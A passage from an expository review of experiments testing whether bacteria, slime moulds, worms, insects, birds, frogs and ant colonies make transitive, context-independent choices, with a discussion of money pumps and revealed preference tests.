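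Maltose, which the researchers tested as a check, mostly fitted into the middle of the order. But sorbitol shut down the maltose genes almost completely, leaving them about 85% less active than the shared signal predicted. A special link like this between two sugars could create a cycle if it were strong enough to reverse their order without changing their places relative to the others.

One way to judge Wentworth's claim that *E. coli* approximates an expected utility maximizer is by how much growth the bacterium loses through its preferences. In the ten mixtures without ribose, it grew as fast as on the better sugar alone, within measurement error, and in the five with ribose it grew 3–15% faster than on either sugar alone. However, simple models of growth maximization predict that cells activate the genes for one sugar at a time, and in several mixtures they activated both. Aidelberg and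 colleagues suggest that the cells are preparing for the better sugar to run out, but allow that the bacterium's choices may not always be optimal. Preparation is a plausible goal, but adding it to the utility function after seeing the results makes Wentworth's claim easier to satisfy.

Gene activity is also not the same as eating, but the two generally agree. *Regulation of metabolism in Escherichia coli during growth on mixtures* (2018) states that the bacterium usually first consumes the sugar that gives the fastest growth.

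Bacteria also choose where to swim. Kalinin, Neumann and colleagues (2010), in *Responses of Escherichia coli Bacteria to Two Opposing Chemoattractant Gradients*, placed cells between two equally potent attractants, methyl-aspartate and serine, whose concentrations rose in opposite directions. The cells' direction depended on the ratio between two receptors, Tar for methyl-aspartate and Tsr for serine. This ratio varied with the density of the culture in which the cells had grown. Park and Aminzare, in *A Mathematical Description of Bacterial Chemotaxis in Response to Two Stimuli*, have since modelled how the receptor ratio in single cells affects the way a whole population moves.

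This is state-dependent choice in an organism without a nervous system. An experimenter who tested some pairs of attractants on cells from a sparse culture and others on cells from a dense one might find a cycle in the combined results, even if no cell had cyclic preferences. Kalinin's experiment couldn't reveal a cycle, because it had only two options and a cycle needs at least three. Neither it nor the sugar study was designed to test transitivity, and neither included a money pump. The sugar results do suggest that a pump using those six sugars would fail, since their ranking contains no cycle.

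### Slime moulds

The slime mould *Physarum polycephalum* lives on damp logs and leaves. It spends most of its life as a spreading sheet that counts as a single giant cell with millions of nuclei (Beekman and Latty, 2015, *Brainless but Multi-Headed*). A piece cut from it becomes a new individual. The mould moves by rhythmic contractions that drive fluid through its body and shift its mass. *Decision-making in light-trapped slime molds involves active mechanical processes* (2025) examines this process in moulds confined by blue light.

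Slime moulds reliably pick the better of two options that differ in one respect, such as the richness of the food. In *Irrational decision-making in an amoeboid organism*, Latty and Beekman (2010) made them weigh food against light, which slime moulds avoid. The six options were oatmeal at three concentrations, each in the light or in the dark, according to Scientific American's *Think you're sometimes irrational?* Well-fed moulds most often chose the richest food in the dark and least often the poorest food in the light. Starved moulds had similar preferences but were more willing to enter the light for rich food. The moulds' choices between two options were transitive.

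National Geographic's *Brainless slime mould makes decisions like humans* reports that slime moulds were equally likely to choose a 3% oatmeal mixture in the dark and a 5% mixture in the light. When the researchers added a 1% mixture in the dark, the split between the original two became about 80% to 20% in favour of the 3% mixture. This decoy was clearly worse than the 3% mixture, which was equally dark and richer, but not clearly worse than the 5% mixture, which was richer but lit. The shift violates independence. It also violates regularity, unless the decoy drew at least three moulds in eight.

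The same organism can therefore pass the test of transitivity and fail the test of independence. The mould seems to judge foods partly against the others on offer, not by fixed values alone. Latty and Beekman asked whether such comparative judgement comes from the way brains work, and their result shows that it doesn't require a brain. Reid, MacDonald and colleagues (2016), in *Decision-making without a brain*, also found evidence of comparison. They gave slime moulds a version of the two-armed bandit, in which the chooser must sample two sources repeatedly to learn which yields more, and found that the moulds compared the relative quality of the options over many samples. And when a mould links two foods by the shorter of two routes, it appears to respond to the ratio of the lengths, not the difference between them.

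It's less clear how a poor food changes the balance between two better ones. *Collective Irrationality and Positive Feedback*, a 2011 study, suggests that the cause is positive feedback, in which movement towards an option encourages more movement towards it. A small early advantage for the 3% food could then grow into a large one.

### Worms

The worm *C. elegans* uses smell and taste to find the bacteria it eats. In *Irrational behavior in C. elegans arises from asymmetric modulatory effects*, Shachar Iwanir and colleagues put 100 to 200 worms in the middle of a dish, with one attractant in two opposite quarters and another in the remaining two. A chemical at each source immobilized the worms that reached it, and the researchers counted them after at least an hour. They tested all 378 pairs of 28 options, made up of different doses of seven chemicals, plus one blank. In more than 85% of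 cases, worms preferred whichever option had attracted them more strongly when tested against the blank.

The 28 options make 3,276 trios, but many pairs had few repeats, so the researchers could classify only 351 with confidence. Of these, 243 contained three different stimuli, and about 3% of those, or roughly seven, formed full cycles. The researchers estimated that 10–15% of cases overall were intransitive, but warned that this figure depends heavily on which chemicals were tested and how much data there was. Violations were more common among trios of odours than among trios that mixed odours with salts. If inconsistency came from the difficulty of comparing unlike things, one would expect the opposite.

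In the clearest cycle, worms preferred trimethylthiazole to isoamyl alcohol, isoamyl alcohol to diacetyl, and diacetyl to trimethylthiazole. The researchers had searched for such a trio and adjusted the doses to strengthen the effect, so the result is good evidence that worms can have cyclic preferences but little evidence of how often they do.

To find the cause, Iwanir and colleagues spread one odour evenly through the dish and watched how worms responded to a source of another. With a moderate background of diacetyl, worms avoided trimethylthiazole, which normally attracts them, but a background of trimethylthiazole did not change their attraction to diacetyl. One pair of sensory neurons, called AWA, detects both odours, apparently through different receptors. Mutant worms without the AWA receptor for diacetyl still approached trimethylthiazole against a diacetyl background. The inconsistency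 therefore seems to begin in the sensory neurons, when one odour alters the worm's response to another without an equal effect in return.

Cohen, Teichman and colleagues (2019), in *Bounded rationality in C. elegans is explained by circuit-specific normalization*, found a similar interaction by adding a third odour, C, to a choice between a more attractive odour, A, and a less attractive one, B. In most combinations C had no detectable effect on how strongly the worms preferred A to B, but it did when it acted on a neuron that detects A but not B. For example, both AWC neurons detect benzaldehyde (A), AWA neurons detect pyrazine (B), and only one of the AWC neurons detects butanone (C). Adding butanone reduced the worms' preference for benzaldehyde over pyrazine. Some combinations reversed the preference.

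The researchers explain this by normalization, in which a neuron scales down its response to each odour when it also detects others. In a simplified version, a neuron's response to an odour is the odour's strength divided by one plus the total strength of all the odours it detects. Suppose A acts on two neurons with a strength of 3 each, B acts on two different neurons with a strength of 1.5 each, and C acts on one of A's neurons with a strength of 6.

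| | Response to A | Response to B | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without C | 3/4 + 3/4 = 1.50 | 1.5/2.5 + 1.5/2.5 = 1.20 | A |
| With C | 3/10 + 3/4 = 1.05 | 1.5/2.5 + 1.5/2.5 = 1.20 | B |

Further experiments support the account. Mutants with two copies of the vulnerable AWC neuron, and none of its counterpart, reversed their preferences at lower doses of C. When four neurons detected A, so that C interfered with only a quarter of them, the effect was no longer consistent. The model also predicted a weak violation through the other AWC neuron, and the researchers then found one, but only at the highest dose. However, to explain why most violations involved one AWC neuron, they had to assume that worms give that neuron extra weight when smelling benzaldehyde.

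Cohen and colleagues tested whether worms avoid benzaldehyde together with butanone, which would be sensible if the combination signals something bad in nature. They put both odours in one spot, and the mixture was more attractive to worms than benzaldehyde alone. They conclude that the violation is "a 'bug', not a 'feature'". They also acknowledge that little is known about the worm's life in the wild, and that foods that vanish and reappear could make such choices worthwhile, as in McNamara's model.

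Neither study shows that inconsistent choices leave worms with less food, since the worms were choosing between drops of chemicals. In *The nematode worm C. elegans chooses between bacterial foods* (2023), Katzen, Chung and colleagues found that worms choose between real bacterial foods as if maximizing utility.

### Pooled populations

Each worm in a standard odour test makes one choice and then stops moving, so the results show the proportion of worms that chose each odour. A group can have cyclic preferences even when none of its members does, as in Condorcet's example of majority voting. The worms were genetically identical and grew up in the same conditions, which makes large differences between them less likely but doesn't rule them out. Iwanir and colleagues therefore retested the few worms that had chosen trimethylthiazole over diacetyl. If those worms had a stable ranking that differed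 from the majority's, they should have chosen trimethylthiazole again, but they significantly preferred diacetyl.

This rules out stable differences between worms as the explanation. Each worm could still have a consistent ranking at any given moment, but one that changes from moment to moment. By the triangle inequality, the choices alone can rule this out only if the three majorities around the cycle average more than two thirds. The background experiments are better evidence, because they show directly that one odour changes the response to another.

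Violations of regularity avoid the problem, because no mixture of fixed rankings can produce them, whether the rankings differ between worms or change within one worm. A worm that ranks diacetyl first among three odours would also choose it if the only alternative were isoamyl alcohol. Adding a third odour can therefore lower diacetyl's share but not raise it. Yet when Iwanir and colleagues replaced a blank with trimethylthiazole, diacetyl's share rose from about a third of the worms to over half, even though only about 10% chose trimethylthiazole. If the groups of worms were otherwise alike, at least one worm in six must have chosen diacetyl only because trimethylthiazole was there. The slime moulds' shift towards the 3% food supports the same kind of inference.

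Pooling can also hide inconsistency. If half the worms on a dish preferred A to B, B to C and C to A, and the other half had the opposite cycle, every pair would split evenly and the pooled choices would look consistent. Cohen and colleagues tested 200 to 400 worms per dish, so their finding that choices were mostly consistent is about averages, and they describe their model as one of average behaviour.

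The sugar experiments pooled far larger numbers of cells, but Aidelberg and colleagues also used the glow of individual bacteria to measure their gene activity. The cells formed a single cluster around the average, with no sign of separate groups specializing in different sugars, so the average was a good guide to the typical cell, at least for gene activity.

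## Foraging and mate-choice experiments on insects, birds and frogs

The worms each chose only once, but bees and birds keep returning for food, so an experimenter can offer the same individual every pair of options many times. Much of the best-known evidence that animals choose inconsistently comes from such experiments.

### Cycles in bees and jays

In *Intransitivity of preferences in honey bees* (1994), Sharoni Shafir gave 15 honeybees choices between pairs of artificial flowers that differed in depth and in how much sugar water they delivered. Three of the bees preferred flower A to B, B to C and C to D, but D to A. The other 12 made choices that a single ranking could explain. This is modest evidence, because a bee that was indifferent between all four flowers would show this exact cycle by chance one time in 16, so 15 indifferent bees would produce about one. The strength of the evidence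 therefore depends on how strong the three bees' preferences were.

Thomas Waite, then at Ohio State University, found a more widespread pattern in gray jays, which hide hundreds of food items a day. He placed two wire-mesh tubes at equal distances from a perch in Algonquin Provincial Park, Ontario, and 12 semi-tame wild jays hopped into one or the other to collect raisins. The options were one raisin 28 cm inside a tube, two raisins 42 cm inside, and three raisins 56 cm inside. Going deeper presumably felt more dangerous to the birds. Each jay chose 50 times between each pair of options.

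On average, the jays took one raisin over two on 71% of visits and two over three on 82%. Strong stochastic transitivity would then require them to take one over three on at least 82% of visits, but they did so on only 48%. All 12 birds failed both the strong and the intermediate condition.

The evidence for actual cycles is weaker. Five birds took three raisins over one more often than not, so their majority choices form a cycle. Only three of the five did so by a margin that would be surprising in a single bird, and even those margins would not be surprising in the most extreme of 12 birds. Six others slightly favoured the single raisin, so their majority choices still fit a ranking of one raisin first, two second and three last.

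### Comparing one attribute at a time

A jay could choose between tubes by giving each an overall score that combines food and danger, then taking the one with the higher score. Biologists call this absolute evaluation, because the score doesn't depend on what else is on offer. Absolute evaluation can't explain Waite's averages. If one raisin scores higher than two, and two score higher than three, then one must beat three by the sum of both margins, so the preference for one over three should be stronger, not weaker.

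Shafir and Waite also considered comparative evaluation, in which the animal compares the options on each attribute separately. Suppose a jay counts 2 points against a tube for every 14 cm of extra depth. It counts 1 point for one extra raisin but 4 points for two, because it barely notices the smaller difference. Between one raisin and two, depth outweighs food by 2 points to 1, so the jay takes the nearer food. The same happens between two raisins and three. Between one raisin and three, depth and food both count for 4 points, so the jay is indifferent, much as the real jays were. The job candidate who overlooked a $500 difference in salary but not a $1,000 one was choosing in the same way.

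Comparative evaluation saves effort. Bateson, Healy and Hurly (2002), in *Irrational choices in hummingbird foraging behaviour*, cite the psychologist Amos Tversky's argument that it is easier to compare like with like than across attributes. A jay that compares raisins with raisins has less need to work out how much danger a raisin is worth. Comparative evaluation also usually gives consistent choices, so Shafir's 12 consistent bees could have been using it too.

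Waite's second explanation came from models in which inconsistent choice is optimal. He calculated that a forager that maximizes its rate of energy gain but often makes mistakes might choose one raisin over two 61% of the time, two over three 64% of the time, and one over three 50% of the time. He did not claim that the jays' choices were adaptive.

### Adding a third flower

If animals evaluate options by comparing them, adding an option could change their preference between the existing ones. Bateson and colleagues describe an early test by Hurly and Oseen (1999), who gave rufous hummingbirds flowers whose nectar varied by different amounts from one visit to the next. The birds avoided the more variable flower when choosing between two kinds, but preferred the one with intermediate variability when choosing among three. All four birds tested with both two and three kinds took the intermediate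 flower more often when there were three kinds, which violates regularity.

Bateson and colleagues then ran a larger experiment with 16 wild male hummingbirds in Alberta. The birds drank from a plate of 18 wells, where coloured rings marked the three kinds of nectar. Each bird chose between two kinds in one treatment and among all three in the other, and the researchers analysed its last 100 visits in each.

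| | Sweet flower | Large flower | Decoy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nectar (microlitres) | 15 | 45 | 10 |
| Sugar | 40% | 30% | 35% |
| Estimated energy gain (joules per second) | 81.9 | 92.0 | 59.5 |
| Share of visits, two kinds | 41% | 59% | – |
| Share of visits, three kinds | 28% | 54% | 17% |

The decoy is worse than the sweet flower on both sugar and volume, but it has more sugar than the large flower. In people, a decoy like this makes the option that is better on both attributes more popular. One explanation is that people rank the options on each attribute. With two flowers, each comes first on one attribute and second on the other. Adding the decoy drops the large flower to third on sugar, while the sweet flower stays first on sugar and second on volume. Bateson and colleagues therefore expected the sweet flower to become more popular.

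Instead, the sweet flower lost ground. The large flower's share of visits to the original two rose from 59% to 66%, which violates independence. Bateson and colleagues suggest that the birds may have attended only to volume, which varied far more than sweetness did. The decoy resembles the sweet flower in volume, so it would then draw most of its visits from that flower.

The experiment provides less evidence against regularity. The large flower's overall share fell, as regularity allows. Seven birds visited one of the original flowers more often after the decoy appeared, by one to nine visits in 100, but sampling error could easily produce each of these increases. The birds also had to learn new colours in the second treatment, so some of the changes in individual birds may reflect how well they learned.

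In *Context-dependent violations of rational choice in honeybees (Apis mellifera) and gray jays*, Shafir, Waite and Smith (2002) added a relatively unattractive third option to a choice between two. Both species increased their relative preference for the original option that more closely resembled the new one. The jays also chose that option more often in absolute terms, which violates regularity, the principle that adding an option should not make an existing one more likely to be chosen.

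Fruit bats behaved more like the jays. Hemingway, Aversa and colleagues (2021), in *Context-dependent preferences in wild fruit bats*, offered 18 Jamaican fruit bats ripe banana and papaya, with or without unripe banana. When unripe banana was available, ripe banana's share of the choices between ripe banana and papaya rose by 20 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8 to 35). Most bats made fewer than 20 choices per test, and only two showed a significant change in preference individually. Earlier work had found no such effect in a related species, the frog-eating bat, and Hemingway and colleagues suggest that diet may explain the difference.

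### Hunger as an explanation

Experimenters can tell people what each option offers, but an animal has to learn this by trying the options, often hundreds of times. If the options are foods, some sets of options will leave the animal hungrier than others. Schuck-Paim, Pompilio and Kacelnik argue in *State-Dependent Decisions Cause Apparent Violations of Rationality in Animal Choice* that these differences in hunger may explain some of the effects that other researchers attributed to comparative evaluation.

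In one experiment, starlings chose between a larger meal after a longer delay and a smaller meal after a shorter one. Both meals provided the same amount of food per second of delay, but the birds also had to wait a minute between trials, so the larger meal provided more food per minute overall. For example, five pellets after 10 seconds and two pellets after 4 seconds both come to half a pellet per second. With the extra minute included, the five-pellet meal provides 4.3 pellets a minute and the two-pellet meal 1.9.

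The researchers used two decoys, each offering half as much food per second of delay as the main options. One decoy was a large meal and the other a small one, so starlings trained with the large one ate more. To test whether this difference in food affected the birds' choices, they first left out the decoys and gave the birds the same amount of extra food each decoy would have provided. The birds preferred the larger, later meal more strongly when they had eaten less.

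They then trained two groups of six starlings with the decoys. They did not control food intake in one group, and those birds again tended to favour the larger meal more when the poorer decoy was in use, although the difference fell just short of statistical significance. In the other group, they equalized intake with extra food, and the difference disappeared. In both groups, displaying the decoy during the choice had no detectable effect when the birds' training was the same.

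This is good evidence that hunger alone can produce what looks like a decoy effect. It is weaker evidence that decoys have no other effect on starlings, because an experiment on groups of six could miss a moderate effect.

The same explanation may apply to the hummingbirds. Based on their choices and the estimated energy gains, the birds took in energy about 5% more slowly while feeding when the decoy was present. Hungrier birds might have been choosier and so favored the large flower, which was the best source of energy. However, each bird could drink from as many wells as it liked and came back about every ten minutes, so it could easily have made up the shortfall. Schuck-Paim and her colleagues call for an analysis of the intervals between visits before anyone decides whether hunger explains the result.

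They also apply the explanation to a second jay experiment by Waite. One group of jays first chose 25 times between one raisin and three at the same depth, while another group chose between two identical single raisins. Both groups then chose between one raisin near the entrance of a tube and three raisins deep inside another. The second group was more willing to go deep. By then the first group had collected about 62 raisins each and the second only 25, so the second group had more reason to take risks for food.

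Hunger does not easily explain the jays' intransitive choices. An average bird collected about 65 raisins in the test of one raisin against two, and about 102 in the test of one against three. If jays with plenty of food take fewer risks, they should have favoured the single raisin more strongly when the alternative was three, but they favoured it less. Waite also gave the three tests in all six possible orders, with two birds for each order, so a general change in hunger over the session would largely average out.

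### When starlings choose consistently

Tiago Monteiro, Marco Vasconcelos and Kacelnik later tested starlings on larger sets of options. In one experiment the birds learned five options with different waits for food, and in another they learned six with different chances of getting food. The birds then chose from various pairs and trios of these options. Their choices satisfied strong stochastic transitivity, and adding a third option did not change their preference between the other two.

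This makes it unlikely that birds are generally inconsistent, but it doesn't contradict Waite's results. Monteiro's options differed in only one respect within each experiment, so an animal that compares attributes one at a time would have just one comparison to make and would choose consistently. To distinguish the two kinds of evaluation, researchers need options that are better in one respect and worse in another, as Shafir's flowers and Waite's tubes were. *Principles of Economic Rationality in Mice* has the same limitation. Its mice satisfied even strong stochastic transitivity, but each experiment varied only the volume of a reward or only its probability.

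An animal may also compare options while it is learning about them. In *Context-Dependent Preferences in Starlings*, seven birds learned about two options with the same ten-second delay, one in a setting where it was the better option and the other in a setting where it was the worse. When the birds later chose between these two, they took the previously better one 70% of the time. The delay itself also mattered. When both options had been the better one in training, the birds took a five-second option over a ten-second one about 80% of the time. So a starling's memory of an option seems to reflect both how good it was and how it compared with the alternatives at the time.

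Response times can also show whether animals compare options when they choose. Comparing takes time, so a bird that compares options should respond more slowly to two than to one. *Choosing fast and simply* instead proposes that starlings value each option separately and in parallel. Each option would trigger a peck after a delay that varies from trial to trial, and the bird chooses the option with the shorter delay. A poor option usually has a long delay, so the bird chooses it only when its delay happens to be short. Birds should therefore peck at a poor option sooner when they choose it over another option than when they meet it alone.

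### Choosing mates

Mate choice avoids the problem of hunger, and a mistake may be more costly than a wasted trip to a flower. Female túngara frogs choose males by their calls. According to Science News' *Decoy switches frogs’ mating call preference*, they tend to prefer long, low croaks in quick succession. Amanda Lea and Michael Ryan, in *Irrationality in mate choice revealed by túngara frogs* (2015), played recorded calls of three simulated males to females. Call B was the fastest, call A was intermediate in speed and tone, and call C, the decoy, was low but slow. The economist Natenzon (2015), in *Comment on “Irrationality in mate choice revealed by túngara frogs”*, sets out the results:

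| Calls on offer | Chose B | Chose A | Chose C | Number of females |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A or B | 63% | 37% | – | 118 |
| All three | 28% | 55% | 17% | 40 |
| All three, with C out of reach | 39% | 61% | – | 79 |
| A or C | – | 84% | 16% | 90 |
| B or C | 69% | – | 31% | 90 |

When the frogs heard two calls at a time, they ranked B first, A second and C last. When all three calls were playing, they preferred A to B, even when C came from the ceiling and they could not reach it. A's share rose from 37% to 55% or 61%, depending on the setup, which clearly violates regularity. The rise to 61% is more than three times its standard error. The results combine many females, but differences in taste between them don't explain the change, because a mixture of fixed rankings can't violate regularity.

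Natenzon thinks the frogs may still have a consistent ranking but be unsure how the calls compare. People find it easier to tell which of two options is better when the options are similar, and A and C are similar calls. The frogs made the fewest mistakes on this pair, choosing C over A only 16% of the time. Suppose a frog that hears all three calls can tell only that A is better than C. Three of the six possible rankings remain: A, B, C; A, C, B; and B, A, C. A is best in two of them, so the frog should choose A.

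On this account, the decoy changes the frog's beliefs about the males but not its preferences. This would also explain why the decoy worked from the ceiling, because a frog can still compare the other males with one it can't reach. Natenzon's explanation depends on frogs being very uncertain about B, so the effect should shrink if they hear each call for longer. Choices should also shift towards B if the third call is inferior to B and easy to compare with it.

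Lea suggests a simpler explanation in *Froggy Went a Courtin'* (University of Texas at Austin, 2015). Females are in danger from predators while they choose, so they may follow a rule such as avoiding the most extreme male. The frogs have a reason to choose this way under both explanations, but they have a consistent ranking of males only under Natenzon's.

In *Mate choice in fruit flies is rational and adaptive* (2017), Arbuthnott and colleagues gave male fruit flies a choice between two females at a time, testing all 45 pairs of ten inbred lines. They concluded that the males' preferences were transitive. This is compatible with the frog results, because the frogs' choices between two calls were also transitive and became inconsistent only when they heard a third. The fly experiment never offered more than two females at once, so it could not have revealed the same inconsistency.

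The fly study also tested each male only once, because mating can change a male's later behaviour, so its result applies to the population, not to individual flies. The researchers acknowledge that the females' behaviour probably affected which pairs mated. If females from some lines mate more readily, the outcomes could form a neat ranking even if males had no consistent preferences.

*Female mate choice in convict cichlids is transitive*, a 2013 study of a freshwater fish, avoids both problems. The researchers tested each female with every pair of three males and measured her preference by how long she spent in front of each one. Three pairs have eight possible sets of results, and only two are cycles, so a female with no preferences would look transitive 75% of the time. The researchers used 75% as their baseline and found that the females were transitive more often than that. Studies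 that test each animal on a single trio need this correction because even a high rate of transitivity may be close to chance.

In *Male attractiveness in fruit flies is influenced by previous exposure of females*, Poissonnier, Danchin and Isabel (2024) found that females' choices depended on how attractive the males they had met earlier were. They point out that a male of medium quality is the best available only if all the others are worse. A female that becomes less choosy after meeting only poor males may have learned what to expect, so this kind of dependence on context isn't a sign of incoherence.

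### Ant colonies

A rock ant colony has to agree on one nest, even though its scouts find the candidates separately. Researchers can also make an ant choose alone, which lets them compare a colony's consistency with that of its members.

Scientific American's *Mindless Collectives Better at Rational Decision-Making Than Brainy Individuals* describes an experiment with 26 colonies. The colonies split about equally between two nests, A and B, each better in some respects. The researchers then added a decoy, a third nest that resembled one of the two but was worse, such as a version of B with a brighter interior. The decoys had no detectable effect on the colonies' choices.

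Takao Sasaki and Stephen Pratt then tested single ants as well, and report in *Emergence of group rationality from irrational individuals* that lone ants switched their preference between two nests when an unattractive decoy nest was present, but whole colonies did not. The likely reason is that a colony can choose without any ant comparing the nests. Scouts that find a good nest lead others to it, and when enough ants have gathered there, the colony begins to move in. If few ants see both the decoy and the other nests, the decoy has little chance to distort their judgement.

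*Rational time investment during collective decision making in Temnothorax ants* found a similar difference between lone ants and colonies in how long they took to decide. When two nests are nearly equal, the choice matters little, so it makes sense to decide quickly. Lone ants took longer to choose between similar nests, as people do, but colonies took less time. Sasaki, Pratt and Kacelnik (2018), in *Parallel vs. comparative evaluation of alternative options by colonies and individuals*, add that having many options harms lone ants' decisions more than colonies' decisions.

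Consistent choices can still be inaccurate, though. In another experiment, colonies were better than lone ants at picking the better of two similar nests, but worse when the difference was large. The recruitment that helps a colony detect small differences can also commit it to a poor nest that its scouts happened to find first. Similar feedback may cause the inconsistency in slime moulds. So whether a collective is more coherent than its parts seems to depend on how it combines their information.

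### Could the jays' preferences have been changing?

Michel Regenwetter, whose mixture model attributes inconsistent choices to a ranking that changes from moment to moment, reviewed this research with four colleagues in *The Quarterly Review of Biology* in 2021. Their guide, *Key concepts, mathematical models, and statistical techniques for testing animal behavior rationality*, explains to biologists how to test animals for transitivity and reanalyses data from prominent studies. According to the publisher's summary, researchers have typically not provided enough evidence for their claims that animals choose rationally or irrationally, a criticism that applies to both the fruit fly and the bee studies.

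Regenwetter and his colleagues describe five difficulties. Pooled choices can misrepresent individual ones, it is mathematically hard to work out what a varied population of consistent choosers could do, and ordinary statistical tests don't suit hypotheses about the order of several proportions. Researchers also have to decide how much weight to give to simplicity. Finally, they often reject the same weak hypothesis and then claim support for different theories. The decoy experiments are open to this last objection. Hummingbirds' preferences shifted away from the flower that resembled the decoy in volume, while those of bees and jays shifted towards the option that resembled the decoy. Both results are evidence against fixed values, but no single rule of comparison has yet predicted both.

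*Advancing preference testing in humans and animals* cites Regenwetter's earlier work as showing that violations of transitivity are relatively rare. It proposes that anyone who ranks options from paired choices should also report an "intransitivity ratio" as a measure of the ranking's quality.

Waite published each jay's choices, so we can check whether changing preferences could explain them. If a bird's preferences are transitive at every moment, then by the triangle inequality, the sum of the first two proportions below, minus the third, can't exceed 1.

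| | One over two | Two over three | One over three | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 12 jays | 71% | 82% | 48% | 1.05 |
| Jay with the strongest preference for three over one | 58% | 74% | 32% | 1.00 |
| Jay with the highest sum | 78% | 100% | 48% | 1.30 |

Eight of the 12 birds exceed the limit, but with only 50 choices per pair, each sum has a standard error of about 0.1. Most of the excesses are smaller than 0.2, so sampling error could explain them. It could also explain why the average is slightly above 1.

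The two birds in the table show that the result depends heavily on the test. The first took three raisins over one on 68% of visits, which by the usual standard is the most convincing cycle in the experiment. But its sum is exactly 1, so a mixture of consistent rankings fits its choices perfectly. The second bird was almost indifferent between one raisin and three, so it barely has a cycle, but its choices are much harder to explain with such a mixture. It took two raisins over three on all 50 visits, which suggests that it always ranked two above three. If so, whenever it ranked one above two, it also ranked one above three. It took one over two on 39 of 50 visits, so it should have taken one over three about as often or more, but it did so only 24 times. A gap that large would arise by chance in about 2 of every 1,000 such comparisons, or in about one of every 40 experiments with 12 birds.

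Even this bird's preferences may have been transitive at every moment. The inequality applies only if the bird's mix of rankings stayed the same throughout, but Waite tested one pair for 50 visits before moving on to the next. If the bird became bolder between tests, perhaps because it got used to the tubes, its choices could exceed the limit even though its preferences were always transitive. An experimenter could largely rule this out by offering all three pairs in random order within one session.

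## Budget experiments from worms to shoppers

Waite's jays chose between three fixed combinations of food and danger. In economists' revealed preference test, the combinations vary. Experimenters change the prices of two goods, record how much of each the chooser buys, and check whether one utility function could explain all the purchases. Prices can be set in lever presses, tokens or swallows instead of money, so researchers have given the test to worms, rats and monkeys as well as people.

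### Two purchases that contradict each other

Suppose a shopper has 10 coins to spend on apples and rolls. On Monday an apple costs 2 coins and a roll costs 1, and the shopper buys 4 apples and 2 rolls. On Tuesday the prices are swapped, and the shopper buys 2 apples and 4 rolls.

| | Cost on Monday, prices (2, 1) | Cost on Tuesday, prices (1, 2) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 apples, 2 rolls | 10 (bought) | 8 |
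| 2 apples, 4 rolls | 8 (not bought) | 10 (bought) |

On Monday the shopper could have bought Tuesday's basket and had 2 coins left for more food. If more food is better, the shopper must value Monday's basket more than Tuesday's. But by the same reasoning, Tuesday's purchase implies the opposite, so no utility function can explain both. With more purchases, a contradiction can also involve a chain of baskets. Economists call the rule against all such contradictions the generalized axiom of revealed preference. A chooser's purchases obey this rule if and only if they are consistent with maximizing some utility function.

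The economist Sydney Afriat proposed measuring how serious a violation is by how far the budgets must be shrunk on paper before the contradiction disappears. With 9 coins, the shopper could still have bought the other basket and had a coin left over. With 8 coins, the other basket would take the whole budget, so turning it down no longer shows that it was worth less. The efficiency index is therefore 8/10, or 0.8.

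A trader could also profit from this shopper. On Monday she sells the shopper 4 apples and 2 rolls from her stock for 10 coins, then buys 2 apples and 4 rolls in the market for 8. On Tuesday she sells the shopper those 2 apples and 4 rolls for 10 and buys 4 apples and 2 rolls for 8. She ends with the stock she began with and 4 of the 20 coins the shopper spent. Lanier, Polisson and Quah (2026) use the same example at half the scale in *Revealed preference with optimal transport*. Unlike the victim of the classic money pump, this shopper never pays to get back something they gave up. They lose only in the sense that buying the same two baskets in the opposite order would have cost 16 coins.

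The two measures agree here, at a fifth of spending, but they can differ widely. If the basket the shopper turned down had cost 9.9 coins on one day and 6 on the other, shrinking the budgets by 1% would remove the contradiction, so the index would be 0.99. The trader would still make 4.1 of the 20 coins spent.

### The random benchmark

Passing the test is weak evidence of coherence if almost anyone would pass it. A shopper who has 10 coins one day and 20 the next, at the same prices, can't contradict themselves if they spend everything both days. Contradictions are possible only if the budgets cross, meaning the shopper can afford some baskets only on the first day and others only on the second.

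Even when budgets cross, the test may be weak. At the prices above, the shopper contradicts themselves only by spending more than two thirds of the money on apples when apples are expensive and less than one third when they are cheap. Someone who divided the money at random each day would pass 89% of the time. Researchers therefore simulate random choosers on the same budgets and compare their pass rate with that of the real subjects.

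But a mindless chooser doesn't have to choose at random. Someone who always spends half the money on apples and half on rolls, without looking at the prices, will pass every test of this kind, so it takes very little intelligence to be consistent in these experiments. Katzen and colleagues prove more generally that, with two goods, purchases can't contradict one another if the share spent on each good depends only on relative prices and never falls when that good becomes relatively cheaper.

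### Worms at the border of two foods

In earlier experiments, the nematode *C. elegans* had chosen odours in cycles. Katzen and colleagues tested its choices between two kinds of bacteria. Worms grow somewhat faster on one of them. A gentle vacuum held each worm at the border between two streams of liquid, one for each food, so that its head swung between them. Electrodes recorded every contraction of its throat. The researchers treated these swallows as money, since a swallow spent in one stream is not available for the other. Doubling the density of bacteria in a stream doubled the food per swallow, which halved the price of that food.

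The researchers used seven budgets, each a different combination of food densities. Each of the 203 worms faced only one budget, for 12 minutes, so that it didn't fill up and change its preferences. The average choices contained no contradictions, whether or not the worms had experience of both foods. But random choices from these seven budgets would also contain no contradictions 87% of the time.

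Economists use a much stricter set of 11 budgets with people, which random choosers pass only 6% of the time. The researchers didn't test worms on this set. They predicted the worms' choices from a curve fitted to the results from the seven budgets, and estimated at least a 98% chance of no contradictions. The estimate adds less than it seems to, because the curve rises steadily as the better food gets relatively cheaper, and a chooser with such a curve can't fail the test.

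Averaging also makes the benchmark too lenient. The simulated random chooser makes one random choice per budget, but each real result is an average over 6 to 28 worms. If worms chose at random, their averages would be close to half and half, and a chooser that always spends half on each food is perfectly consistent.

The worms' responses to price are better evidence that they weren't choosing at random. They spent more swallows on the better food as it became relatively cheaper, and spent most of them on the worse food when the better one was very dilute. When they had only one food, doubling its price cut the amount they ate to about a quarter. A utility function that economists often use for human consumers fits the averages closely. *C. elegans food choice exhibits effort discounting-like behavior* reports that worms also value food less if it is hard to consume, much as economic models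 predict, and traces this to differences in how readily they leave patches of food.

It is unclear what the worms were maximizing. A worm maximizing food intake would have stayed in the denser stream, and so would one maximizing growth rate, because the two foods differ too little in quality to make up for a difference in density. The worms ate some of both, and Katzen and colleagues conclude that they probably weren't maximizing fitness, at least as far as food intake goes. Worms may benefit from variety or from keeping track of both foods. They may also be unable to stop a swing of the head quickly enough, in which case the utility function would partly describe the mechanics of head movement.

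### Rats, capuchins and the problem of averages

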